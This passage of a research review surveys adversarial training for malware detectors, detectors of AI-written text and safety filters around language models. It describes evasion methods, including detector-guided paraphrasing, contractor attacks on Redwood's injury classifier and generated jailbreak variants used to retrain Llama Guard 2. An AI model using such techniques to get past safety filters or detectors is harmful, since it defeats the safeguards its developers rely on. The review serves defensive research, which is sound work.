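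Android detectors seem to age faster. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a classifier whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven detectors had an average F1 of 80.4% in the first month after training and 26.7% over three years. Some of the difference from Windows may come from the labels. McFadden and colleagues count an app as malware if two antivirus products flag it, whereas EMBER2024 requires five. When they raised their threshold to four, the detectors misclassified 46.9% of 2022 malware, down from 63.8%.

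### Why random splits hide the decline

Programs in one malware family resemble each other, and a random split puts a family that first appeared in November in both the training and test sets. The classifier's score then includes correct detections of malware that was not available for training in October. *TESSERACT* (2024) gives this as one reason why cross-validation, which repeats random splits, inflates malware results. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), classifiers that sort Android malware by type averaged 74.9% accuracy with a random split, but only 56.4% when they were trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones.

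Splitting by date has pitfalls too. *TESSERACT* warns that if the harmless files and the malware come from different periods, a classifier may learn to distinguish the periods instead. Results also depend on which dates the tester picks, which *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls temporal luck. In that study, DREBIN averaged 0.72 over several training years and a neural network using the same kind of features averaged 0.70, but the network's results varied more from year to year. A test on a single year could easily have reversed their ranking. Rankings can also change when they account for time. MalConv, the raw-byte detector that Lucas and colleagues hardened, does well on the ordinary test set of *EXE-Bench* (2026) but drops in the overall ranking, which also counts performance over time and robustness.

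### Realigning old and new malware

Retraining needs labels for new files, and each label takes an analyst's time or a run in an isolated machine. Ordinary retraining works poorly with few new labels. Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, argue that such retraining doesn't stop a network from relying on features that worked only on old malware. For example, a network trained on many packed (compressed or disguised) programs may treat long runs of data-defining instructions as a sign of malware and miss newer malware that contains few of them.

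Their detector, AdvDA, tries to learn only features that hold for both old and new files. It has three parts. A generator $g$ turns each file into a list of numbers, a classifier $f$ labels the file from that list, and a discriminator tries to guess from the same list whether the file is old or new. Training minimises

$$L\big(f(g(X_S)),Y_S\big)+\lambda_1 L\big(f(g(X_T)),Y_T\big)+\lambda_2\,\Omega(X_S,X_T,g),$$

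where $X_S$ and $Y_S$ are the old files and their labels, $X_T$ and $Y_T$ are the few labelled new ones, and $\Omega$ is large when the discriminator guesses well. The generator therefore learns to describe files in a way that helps the classifier but hides their age. (The "Adv" in the name refers to this contest between networks, not to evasion attacks.) In the original tests, AdvDA matched the accuracy of full retraining with a fifth of the labels.

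In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) asked whether detectors that adapt to new malware can also resist attackers. Their malware comes from March to December 2024, and 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. Li and Bertino (2025) had studied the same collection in *LFreeDA* and found that detectors without adaptation were 7.6 to 12.6 percentage points less accurate than their best adapted detector.

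The old data are from March to May. For each month from July to November, the researchers trained AdvDA on the old data and 500 labelled files from that month, then tested it on the next month's malware at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

### Hardening the detector each month

This version of AdvDA takes an image of a program as input, so the researchers could attack it in two different ways. PGD changes the image's pixels using full knowledge of the network, and the resulting image may not correspond to any working program. MalGuise changes the program file itself, rerouting some internal calls through added filler code without altering what the program does. It uses only the detector's score.

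The study compares an undefended detector with eight hardened models, six hardened with PGD and two with MalGuise. The PGD models use adversarial training, and the MalGuise models use adversarial retraining with a batch made against that month's undefended model. All eight trained on attacked versions of the new month's data, and some also on attacked versions of the old data. The table shows the undefended detector and five of the hardened models, with results averaged over the five months. Attack success and detection are also averaged over the three false positive rates.

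| Attack used in hardening | Data attacked | Success of PGD at 2/255 | Success of PGD at 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255 | New | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD at 2/255 | Old and new | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD at 8/255 | Old and new | About 1% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
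| MalGuise | New | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise | Old and new | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

PGD hardening worked against PGD attacks as long as they stayed within the limit used in training. The hardened model let through 3.2% of attacks at 2/255 but 76% at 8/255. Training at the larger limit stopped most of the attacks at 8/255 but lowered ordinary detection by about 13 points.

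Hardening a model against one attack did not protect it against the other. PGD still succeeded every time against both MalGuise-hardened models. MalGuise succeeded 10% to 15% of the time against the six PGD-hardened models and 13% of the time against the undefended one, but its success varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little. The failure of PGD hardening to stop MalGuise matters more in practice, because criminals distribute programs, not altered images. It also agrees with what Dyrmishi and colleagues found for Windows malware.

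Attacking the old data as well as the new was essential for PGD hardening, cutting attack success from 28.6% to 3.2%, but with MalGuise it gained only two points. Detection of unaltered malware fell by 32 to 44 points, depending on the false positive rate, and the monthly cost rose to 76.8 times that of the undefended detector. Li and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is that PGD's alterations work in much the same way on any file, so resistance learned on old files carries over to new ones, whereas each MalGuise alteration is fitted to one program.

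The lost detection may have a simpler cause. In the version with this loss, attacked programs replaced the unaltered malware in both the old and the new data, so the hardening stage may have included little or no ordinary malware. Lucas and colleagues trained on a mixture of attacked and intact programs and lost far less detection. Li and colleagues didn't try a mixture, so their result is evidence against replacing the old malware with attacked versions, but not necessarily against adding attacked versions to it.

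The 18 hours are a smaller obstacle than the lost detection, at least for a detector retrained once a month. But the old training data contained only about 3,000 malicious programs, and attacking a million at the same speed on the same equipment would take about eight months.

### How much the attack rates leave out

The attack success rates count only malware that all nine models detected before the attack. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves only 54 to 541 programs per test. These programs are also the easiest to recognise, because even the weakest model detected them. Malware that a detector only just detects would probably evade it more often.

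The undefended detector missed about 30% of unaltered malware. MalGuise got less than half that share of the detected programs past it. If the measured attack success rates held for all detected malware, the undefended detector would catch about 61% of programs disguised with MalGuise. The detector hardened on new data alone would catch 66%, and the one hardened on old and new data would catch only 30%, although attacks on it succeeded least often.

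It is also unclear why MalGuise did so poorly against the undefended detector, when it succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv on the same malware. Li and colleagues attribute the low success rate to AdvDA's realigned features and to its image network, which largely ignores small local changes. They didn't test the image network without the realignment, so the low rate is not evidence that adapting to drift makes a detector robust.

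The harmless files have no dates, and the researchers assumed that harmless software stays the same over time. The study therefore can't detect a rise in false alarms like the one in BODMAS.

Both attacks searched each hardened model afresh for errors, but their methods stayed fixed. Nobody designed an attack around the defence, or let an attacker use what worked against July's model to prepare for August's. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest testing a PGD-hardened and a MalGuise-hardened detector together, flagging any file that either one flags. An attacker would then have to fool both, but two detectors with false-positive rates of 1% each could flag up to 2% of harmless files.

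### How often to remake the samples

Li and colleagues made new attacked samples every month, so their results don't show how long a batch stays useful. But the new-data version needed only half an hour of attacks a month, on fewer than 200 malicious programs, so there is little reason to reuse an old batch.

McFadden and colleagues come closer to measuring durability. They followed Android detectors for three years and attacked them with a program that had learned, during the original training period, which harmless code to add to a malicious app.

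| Treatment of the detector | Average F1 over three years | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Hardened once, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates with new attacked samples | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates weakened the model's hardening against this attacker, because each one retrained the model on new apps without any versions altered to evade detection. Without these updates, the hardening did not wear off. Developers should therefore remake the adversarial samples whenever they update the model.

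The 0.6% is probably too favourable, because the attacking program never learned from the updated detectors. In another experiment, the detectors had been hardened once, and an attack with full access to them succeeded 9.9% of the time.

New attack tools can also make the samples outdated. When McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the available code fragments, an attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while an attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3%. A monthly schedule wouldn't prevent this unless the developer also learned of the new tools and added them to the training attack.

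### Attacks on drift detectors

Some operators use a drift detector, which flags files that look unlike the training data so that analysts can check them. An attacker then has to fool the classifier and also avoid being flagged. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested both requirements together, assuming that analysts check the 500 most unusual files in a month.

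Larger changes to a file generally made it easier to fool the classifier alone. But they could make detection more likely with CADE, a drift detector that measures how far a file lies from typical examples of each class, because the altered files began to look unlike anything in the training data. Transcendent, which uses distance from the boundary between classes, was less likely to flag such files. A drift detector can therefore add some protection against evasion, but how much depends on its design. Checking 500 files is also a lot of work, since the two test months had only about 6,200 and 4,100 files.

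Other monitors look for changes in the overall distribution of the classifier's scores. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found that small changes to malware features could leave this distribution almost unchanged. In their least visible attack, the distributions before and after differed by at most 1.2 percentage points at any threshold, so the attack can't have raised the share of malware passing as harmless by more than 1.2 points. Larger changes to the features fooled the classifier more often but also changed the distribution more noticeably.

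## Detectors of AI-written text

Paraphrasing is the natural way to evade a detector of AI-written text, because the disguised text only has to keep its meaning, whereas modified malware has to keep working. The same paragraph can be worded in thousands of ways, and a language model can produce another version in seconds. Developers can therefore also easily generate many paraphrased samples to train the detector on.

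### How detectors separate the two kinds of text

*GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists three commercial detectors that rely on trained classifiers, including GPTZero. To build such a detector, a developer collects texts written by people and by language models, then uses them to fine-tune a pretrained encoder such as RoBERTa (a network that represents text as numbers) to output the probability that a text is machine-written.

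Statistical detectors skip this training and measure how predictable a text is to some reference language model. A common measure is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\big(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\big)^{-1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of words or word pieces in the text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigned to the $i$-th of them, given those before it. A low value means that each word was close to what the model expected. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, measured a median of 26.4 for human answers to a set of questions and 6.4 for ChatGPT's answers, with an old model, GPT-2 XL, as the reference.

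Both kinds of detector depend heavily on how a text is written. Meng and colleagues point out that the human writing in the usual training sets is more colloquial and has more spelling errors than the AI-written text, so a classifier can do well by learning those differences. A paraphrase changes the wording of every sentence, far more than the synonym swaps that fooled classifiers of film reviews and tweets.

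### Scores on direct and rewritten text

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark that separates who supplied the content from who chose the words. They started with 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages). For each one, four open language models each wrote a new text on the same topic, then rewrote both its own text and the human original. The table gives recall for two statistical detectors, meaning the share of texts each detector flags at a threshold that also flags 1% of the human originals.

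| Detector | Written by AI | Written by AI, then rewritten by the same model | Written by a person, then rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

The middle column is the closest to an evasion attack, though a mild one, since the prompts asked for a faithful rewrite and didn't mention detectors. The last column is harder to interpret because missing 85% of those texts is a failure if a school bans all help from AI, but not if it only bans having AI write the essay, in which case flagging them would be the mistake. Two older trained classifiers in the same test had less than 3% recall in every column, even the first.

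Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on ChatGPT's answers. On new answers from the same collection, all five had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.994. A small language model then rewrote 200 of the machine answers to sound more human, first lightly and then heavily. The heavy rewrite lowered the area from 0.990 to 0.962 for the RoBERTa detector and from 0.990 to 0.857 for DistilBERT, a smaller encoder. Baidya and colleagues write that light rewriting never lowered the score, but their results show that it lowered DistilBERT's to 0.951. It made the text easier for the other detectors to spot, perhaps because the rewriting model added patterns of its own.

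A change of material could reduce detector performance more than rewriting did. On a second collection, of answers to Reddit questions, the detector built on DeBERTa, another encoder, had an area under the curve of 0.525 even before any answers were rewritten. It flagged every machine answer in that test, but it also gave the human answers an average probability of 85% of being machine-written. The study doesn't report recall at a 1% false positive rate, which would probably have been close to zero for this detector.

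### How RADAR trains

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) applied adversarial training to this problem by training the attacker as well as the detector. They started with 160,000 human-written web documents. A frozen language model continued the opening of each document, so that every human text $x_h$ was paired with a machine-written text $x_m$. They then trained two other models, a paraphraser and a detector, against each other.

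In each round, the paraphraser rewrites a batch of machine-generated texts, turning each $x_m$ into $x_p$. Its reward is the detector $D$'s estimate of the probability that $x_p$ is human-written. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the paraphraser to make highly rewarded rewrites more likely. The algorithm limits the size of each adjustment and adds a small bonus for variety, which makes the paraphraser less likely to use the same kind of rewrite repeatedly.

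Then the detector trains on all three kinds of text, minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(x_m)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(x_p)\big).$$

There are two machine texts for every human one, so Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 to stop the detector from favouring "machine". In the next round, the paraphraser has to learn to fool the updated detector. When the scores on separate validation texts stop improving, the developer keeps the best detector.

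The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over four collections of text and eight language models.

| Detector | No paraphrasing | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 as paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log rank (statistical) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy (statistical) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

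An area below 0.5 means the detector ranks paraphrased machine text as more human than human text. RADAR lost about five points on ordinary machine text but gained at least 20 over every rival when the paraphraser was GPT-3.5, which was not used in training. (The paper's "31.64%" improvement is the same gain expressed as a ratio.) Oddly, RADAR detected its own paraphraser's output more easily than unparaphrased text. The paraphraser had probably developed recognisable patterns, so the 0.922 is weak evidence of how RADAR would perform against other attackers. The comparison also omits the obvious adaptive attack, which is to train a new paraphraser against the finished detector.

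### Later tests of RADAR

An area under the curve of 0.857 summarizes performance across all thresholds, and detectors with that area can have quite different recall at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, Perrone and Romano measured recall of 66.8% on text generated directly by a model, well below that of the two statistical detectors, and 12.2% on human text that a model had rewritten.

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) list in *DeBERTa-ConPara* a recall of 63.9% for RADAR on RAID, a large benchmark of attacked texts, at a false positive rate of 5%. They also ran RADAR on three other test sets with one fixed threshold, and its average accuracy on the two classes was between 49% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A badly placed threshold could explain part of this low accuracy, since a detector may rank texts fairly well and still misclassify many of them.

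RADAR holds up against ordinary paraphrasing, the attack it was built for. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary paraphrasing raised RADAR's recall at a 1% false positive rate by 8.57%, but paraphrasing guided by a different detector lowered it by 64.49%. The attacker needed no access to RADAR, so a rewriter aimed at RADAR itself would presumably lower its recall at least as much.

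### Retraining on one evader's output

Meng and colleagues tested the simplest form of hardening, adversarial retraining. They had built an evader, a small model that learns to reword text until a given detector classifies it as human-written. They then retrained the detector with the evader's output labelled as machine-written.

Evasion fell steadily as more examples were added to the detector's training data. On a collection of news articles, 200 examples brought the evasion rate down to 11%. But a second evader, trained by the same method and differing only through the randomness of training, brought the rate against the retrained detector back up to 71%. So the detector had mostly learned to recognise the first evader. XDA, the network that finds functions in program files, similarly became vulnerable again when attackers searched for new byte sequences.

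Retraining needed more than 100 examples to beat a rival defence, which the researchers call active paraphrasing. In this defence, a language model rewrites every text, human or machine, before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. The rewriting is meant to remove differences in style so that the detector has to rely on content. Active paraphrasing works before the first attack, whereas retraining needs texts that attackers have already used. A third option, averaging three different detectors, only halved the evasion rate on HC3, a collection of questions with human and ChatGPT answers.

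Active paraphrasing held evasion below 20% on the news articles and mostly below 10% on three other collections, but it also caused the detector to flag more human texts. The share of human texts flagged rose from 14.8% to 64.3% on the news articles, from 0.6% to 10.0% on HC3, from 3.4% to 10.4% on a collection called GPTWiki, and only from 1.2% to 1.8% on the fourth collection. A detector that flagged 64% of texts at random would miss only 36% of the attacks, so much of the apparent protection on news comes from flagging more text overall. The comparison with retraining uses only evasion rates, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detector also flagged more human writing.

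### Better rewrites from few examples

GREATER (2025) trains its attacker to find and change the words a detector depends on most, and it updates attacker and detector together. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, retested GREATER and RADAR using only 32 to 256 labelled training texts. GREATER's average accuracy on unattacked text was 87.2% and RADAR's was 85.4%, both below the 88.4% of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with no hardening. GREATER's average recall at 1% false positives was 76.3%. Neither method was designed for so few examples, so this was a difficult test for both.

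Duan and colleagues' own method, REACT, from May 2026, puts its effort into the quality of the rewrites. It keeps a pool of texts, which at first holds only the training examples. A second, smaller detector stands in for the real one and picks out the most human-looking and the most machine-looking text in the pool. A language model then rewrites a training text to resemble the first and avoid resembling the second. The real detector labels the result, the stand-in learns from that label, and the rewrite joins the pool. After that the real detector trains on the original and the rewrite, with a loss of the form

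$$-\log P(\ell\mid x)\;-\;\alpha\log P(\text{machine}\mid\tilde x)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{pair}},$$

where $\ell$ is the true label of the text $x$ and $\tilde x$ is its rewrite. The last term looks at the detector's internal representations. It pulls a machine text and its rewrite together, and pushes a human text and its machine rewrite apart.

REACT averaged 93.6% accuracy on unattacked text and 80.8% recall at 1% false positives. Four attacks other than the one used in training succeeded, on average, on 10.0% of the machine-written texts that REACT had detected before the attack. These attacks used a model that fills in blanked-out words, a dedicated paraphraser, translation into German and back, and a large language model that imitates examples of human writing.

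The most useful result comes from a control that replaced the search for model texts with a plain instruction to sound human. These are the average success rates of the four attacks on texts from RAID.

| Detector | 128 training texts | 256 training texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 45.4% | 28.5% |
| REACT with plainly prompted rewrites | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| REACT | 17.0% | 20.1% |

The detector was easier to evade after training on the weaker rewrites than with no adversarial training. This may be because plainly prompted rewrites resemble each other, so the detector learns to identify machine-written text by their shared style and becomes less likely to flag text without it.

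REACT also transferred to new material. When trained on one collection and tested on HC3, it scored 86.6% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for GREATER and 52.4% for the ordinary classifier. RADAR scored 35.4%, and its result was identical to two decimal places for every amount of training data and did not vary between random seeds. Twelve separate training runs shouldn't produce identical results, so it is better to ignore this figure than to count it as evidence against RADAR.

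With very little training data, a detector that needs no training can still be the better choice. On RAID texts at a 1% false positive rate, REACT's recall with 32 training texts averaged 33% and varied widely between runs, while Fast-DetectGPT's was about 70%. With 256 training texts, REACT's recall rose to 83%.

### What RAID can and can't test

RAID, which Dugan and colleagues released in 2024, contains more than six million texts generated by eleven language models in eight kinds of writing, along with versions altered by eleven attacks. The attacks include paraphrasing, misspelling and inserting invisible characters. The organisers withhold the labels for a tenth of the collection, which serves as a test set. They set the detection threshold separately for each kind of writing, using human texts of that kind.

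Mady and colleagues' detector, published in October 2026, has an average recall of 96.57% on the hidden set at a 1% false positive rate. Its training set of 1.55 million texts includes about 400,000 machine texts from RAID's public part, many of them attacked. The detector also cleans each text before classifying it, for instance by deleting invisible characters and replacing Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The researchers varied the cleaning of training texts and test texts independently.

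| Training texts | Texts under test | Recall, all texts | Recall, unattacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.57% | 96.98% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% | 95.44% |

Cleaning the training texts turns many attacked samples back into exact copies of their originals. The program then discards them as duplicates, so the detector is never trained on those attacks. Three training runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.7 points on this measure, so the gaps of two or three points in the table may be due to chance, but the drop to 79% is too large to be explained that way.

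Cleaning the text helps almost entirely against two attacks, look-alike letters and invisible spaces. Without cleaning at test time, a detector trained on cleaned text caught 11% of texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible spaces. With cleaning, it caught 97% of both. Cleaning works so well here because it removes the alteration itself, but it does nothing against rewording. Recall on RAID's paraphrased texts ranged from 76% to 90% across the versions of the detector, and training on additional paraphrases didn't improve the best version.

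Training on more of the same attacked samples helped very little. Using about six times as many RAID texts raised recall on the hidden set by 0.55 points but lowered it by 3.4 points on MAGE, a different collection. Other systems on the RAID leaderboard are even more specialised to RAID. MELD, the best with a public checkpoint, catches 99.8% of RAID's machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate but has only 67% balanced accuracy on a set of machine summaries, translations and paraphrases of human text. Mady and colleagues' detector scores 83.5% on that set, though some of its training data came from the same source.

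RAID's public and hidden parts use the same eleven attacks and eleven language models, which were current in 2023. The 96.57% therefore measures resistance to known attacks on text from known, now rather old models. There is little evidence for later models. Baidya and colleagues tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers against five newer open language models. RoBERTa kept an area of at least 0.976 on familiar kinds of question. However, the largest of the five models has only 13 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

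### Rewriting attacks that transfer

Cheng and colleagues used a detector to guide a paraphrasing model towards wording that looks human. With one detector as the guide, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by an average of 87.88% across eight detectors of three kinds. They argue that this happens because all good detectors must learn roughly the same picture of human writing, so text that one classifies as human tends to be classified as human by the rest.

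Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a paraphraser against two detectors and tested it on four. Average recall at 1% false positives was 2.4%, and recall on the two detectors not used in training was 0.2% and 8.9%. None of the four was hardened in the way RADAR was, so the result applies to ordinary detectors. The reward also weighted evasion ten times as heavily as preserving meaning, and they describe the overlap in meaning only as "nontrivial", so some of the rewrites may have lost content that the original writer would want to keep.

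These results can be reconciled with those of Meng and colleagues, whose two evaders differed enough that training on one gave little protection from the other. There are many ways to make a text look human, and each works on most detectors, but a detector trained to spot one learns to spot only that one. If so, the attacker has a lasting advantage over a developer who collects examples only after an attack has been used. Ranganath and Ramesh similarly describe the space of paraphrasing strategies as too vast for adversarial training to cover.

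### Must detection fail in the end?

Hu and colleagues summarise a dispute from 2023 about whether detection is possible at all. Let $H$ and $M$ be the distributions of human and machine text. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of texts. A detector flags some set of texts, so its recall can't exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance:

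$$\text{recall}\;\le\;\text{false positive rate}+\mathrm{TV}(M,H),\qquad \text{area under the ROC curve}\;\le\;\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2 .$$

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI-written text is 0.1, no detector can have more than 11% recall at a 1% false positive rate, or an area under the ROC curve above 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues argued from a bound of this kind that detection gets harder as language models write more like people, and in the limit is no better than random guessing.

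Chakraborty and colleagues replied that detection remains possible, given enough text, unless the two distributions are identical. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of machine samples and 45% of human ones, a distance of 0.1. One sample is almost useless for detection, with a recall of about 1.2% at a 1% false positive rate. Counting the phrase across 100 independent samples from the same source raises recall to roughly 37%, and using 500 samples raises it to about 98%.

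Both arguments are sound but apply to different situations. The reply helps a platform that can examine hundreds of posts from one account. It helps much less with a single essay, because the sentences aren't independent and the author may have written half of them without AI.

Neither argument establishes how large the distance is today, but the detectors' results set a lower bound on it. Binoculars had 93.5% recall at 1% false positives on Perrone and Romano's direct machine text, so the distance for that text was at least 0.925, far too large for the theoretical limit to prevent reliable detection. The 2.4% that Ranganath and Ramesh measured doesn't prove that the distance for their rewritten text is small, because a detector they didn't try might still separate it. Meng and colleagues' first retrained detector caught 89% of its evader's output, so retraining still made that text recognisable,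 assuming false positives had not risen much. So far, the failures seem to reflect the limits of particular detectors more than a limit on detection in principle. However, an attacker can try to shrink the distance by rewriting text to resemble human writing, without waiting for better language models.

### False accusations

OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023. The company had reported that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text in a set of difficult cases and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

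Whether hardening a detector makes false accusations more common depends on the method. Active paraphrasing clearly did, but training on raw attacked texts showed no sign of doing so on RAID. It slightly raised recall on unattacked text at the same false positive rate, although that version of the detector also had more training data.

Average scores can hide higher error rates for some groups of writers. Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on essays by non-native speakers of English, whom earlier detectors had often misjudged. With GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, RADAR's area under the ROC curve was 0.763 on these essays and 0.955 on news. On the essays, RADAR rated a randomly chosen human text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen paraphrased one nearly one time in four. OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier scored 0.364 on the essays, so adversarial training helped, but not enough to justify accusing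 a writer on the basis of RADAR's score.

Successful evasion also makes the remaining accusations less reliable. If a language model wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays. With 93.5% recall it also flags 935 machine essays, so about one in eleven flagged writers is innocent. If everyone who cheats uses a rewriter that cuts recall to 2.4%, the detector flags only 24 machine essays and the same 90 human ones, so nearly four in five flagged writers are innocent.

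## Text filters retrained on the attacks that got through

Developers also use text classifiers as filters around a language model to block harmful requests or answers. Every attack that gets past such a filter gives the developer a new training example. In the two main experiments here, developers retrained filters on these attacks, first with examples from paid attackers and then with machine-made variants.

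### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A filter must reject any continuation in which someone is newly injured or an existing injury gets worse, and the system generates new continuations until the filter accepts one. The choice to ban injuries was arbitrary, but the researchers wanted a rule simple enough for non-experts to apply, so that they could try to bring the failure rate close to zero.

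They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote their own passages. A contractor could submit a passage if they believed it described an injury but the classifier put the probability of injury below 5%. This produced 1,492 examples. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, adding 12,514 more.

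In the third round, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score, as measured by the gradient. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The search resembled the gradient attacks on images, except that a person had to make sure the passage still described an injury. This round added 4,904 examples. Other contractors labelled the examples from all three rounds, so a passage that fooled the classifier was not labelled harmless by default.

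### Minutes per failure

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a passage that fooled each classifier. An attack success rate would have been of little use, because the tool accepted only passages that fooled the classifier and contractors eventually found some for every version. The table gives average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
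|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Effort and success rate are related. If each attempt takes time $t$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected time to a success is

$$T=\frac{t}{p},$$

so doubling the time has the same effect as halving the chance of success per attempt. Time has the advantage that it still distinguishes two filters when a patient attacker can defeat both. It is also closer to what an attacker cares about, which is whether the result is worth the work.

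But the measure depends on who attacks and with what tools. Contractors using the tool broke the hardened classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes they needed to break the original by hand, so the tool cancelled most of the gain from training. The measure also covers only the time it takes to find a failure. An attacker who can reuse a successful input, or copy someone else's, needs much less time.

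The training did no measurable harm on ordinary text. In a test on 100,033 new passages, each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 that described injuries. There were too few misses for the test to show an improvement.

All the classifiers used very strict thresholds and rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This hardly mattered for stories, because the system could generate another continuation, and human raters found the filtered text about as good as the unfiltered text. A filter on users' requests can't replace a rejected request with another one, so it would need a far lower false positive rate.

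Retraining showed little sign of creating new weaknesses, which can happen when it moves a classifier's decision boundary. Passages that contractors wrote to fool the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

### What the project did not show

Four months after the first version of the paper, Redwood Research published a much less favourable account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The project originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. The finished filter still let some injuries through on randomly drawn stories, and training had not lowered that rate.

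The classifier also missed blatant cases. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury. The classifier had trained on few failures this obvious because the contractors had mostly submitted borderline passages. They had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text.

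Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had found a simple trick and repeated it, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent retraining might have blocked each trick early and made the contractors look for others. Another check suggests the classifier had learned little from the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-made validation passages as harmless, although about two-thirds of them described injuries.

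The team said its first announcement had been too positive, but it did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because a small model and poor training choices could explain the result. The doubled search time was measured with contractors who worked in a particular way, so the resistance it shows may not extend to attackers who work differently.

### A thousand variants of each jailbreak

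A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. A developer can train a filter against jailbreaks before release, as Anthropic did with synthetic data for its Constitutional Classifiers. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied what a developer can do after release, assuming some jailbreaks will always get through.

Their method starts with one observed jailbreak. A language model summarises the strategy behind it, then writes new prompts that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 variants per strategy and used them to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks each prompt before the main model answers. The fine-tuning data contained 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts. Finally, they set the classifier's threshold so that the system refused as many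 prompts in the training set as before.

The test used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, with harmful requests that were not in the training data. It also included an altered version of each strategy that the filter had not trained on. After the filter trained on one example of each original strategy, attack success fell by 99.6% on those strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions.

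These are relative reductions. On the altered strategies, attack success fell to about a sixteenth of its former rate, so by the formula above an attacker would need about sixteen times as many attempts. If an attack that used to work half the time now works 3.2% of the time, someone who makes fifty independent attempts still has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider would therefore also need to notice and stop people who keep trying.

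Much of the improvement comes from the variety the variants add, not just from more training. As a control, Peng and colleagues trained the filter on the observed jailbreaks alone, repeated until the training set was as large as before. Average attack success across the original and altered strategies was then 12%, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Using the strongest generator instead of the weakest lowered attack success by about 40%, although the improvement from one model to the next was not steady. Many variants did not faithfully reproduce the original strategy, but training on them still worked, as training on broken programs had for MalConv.

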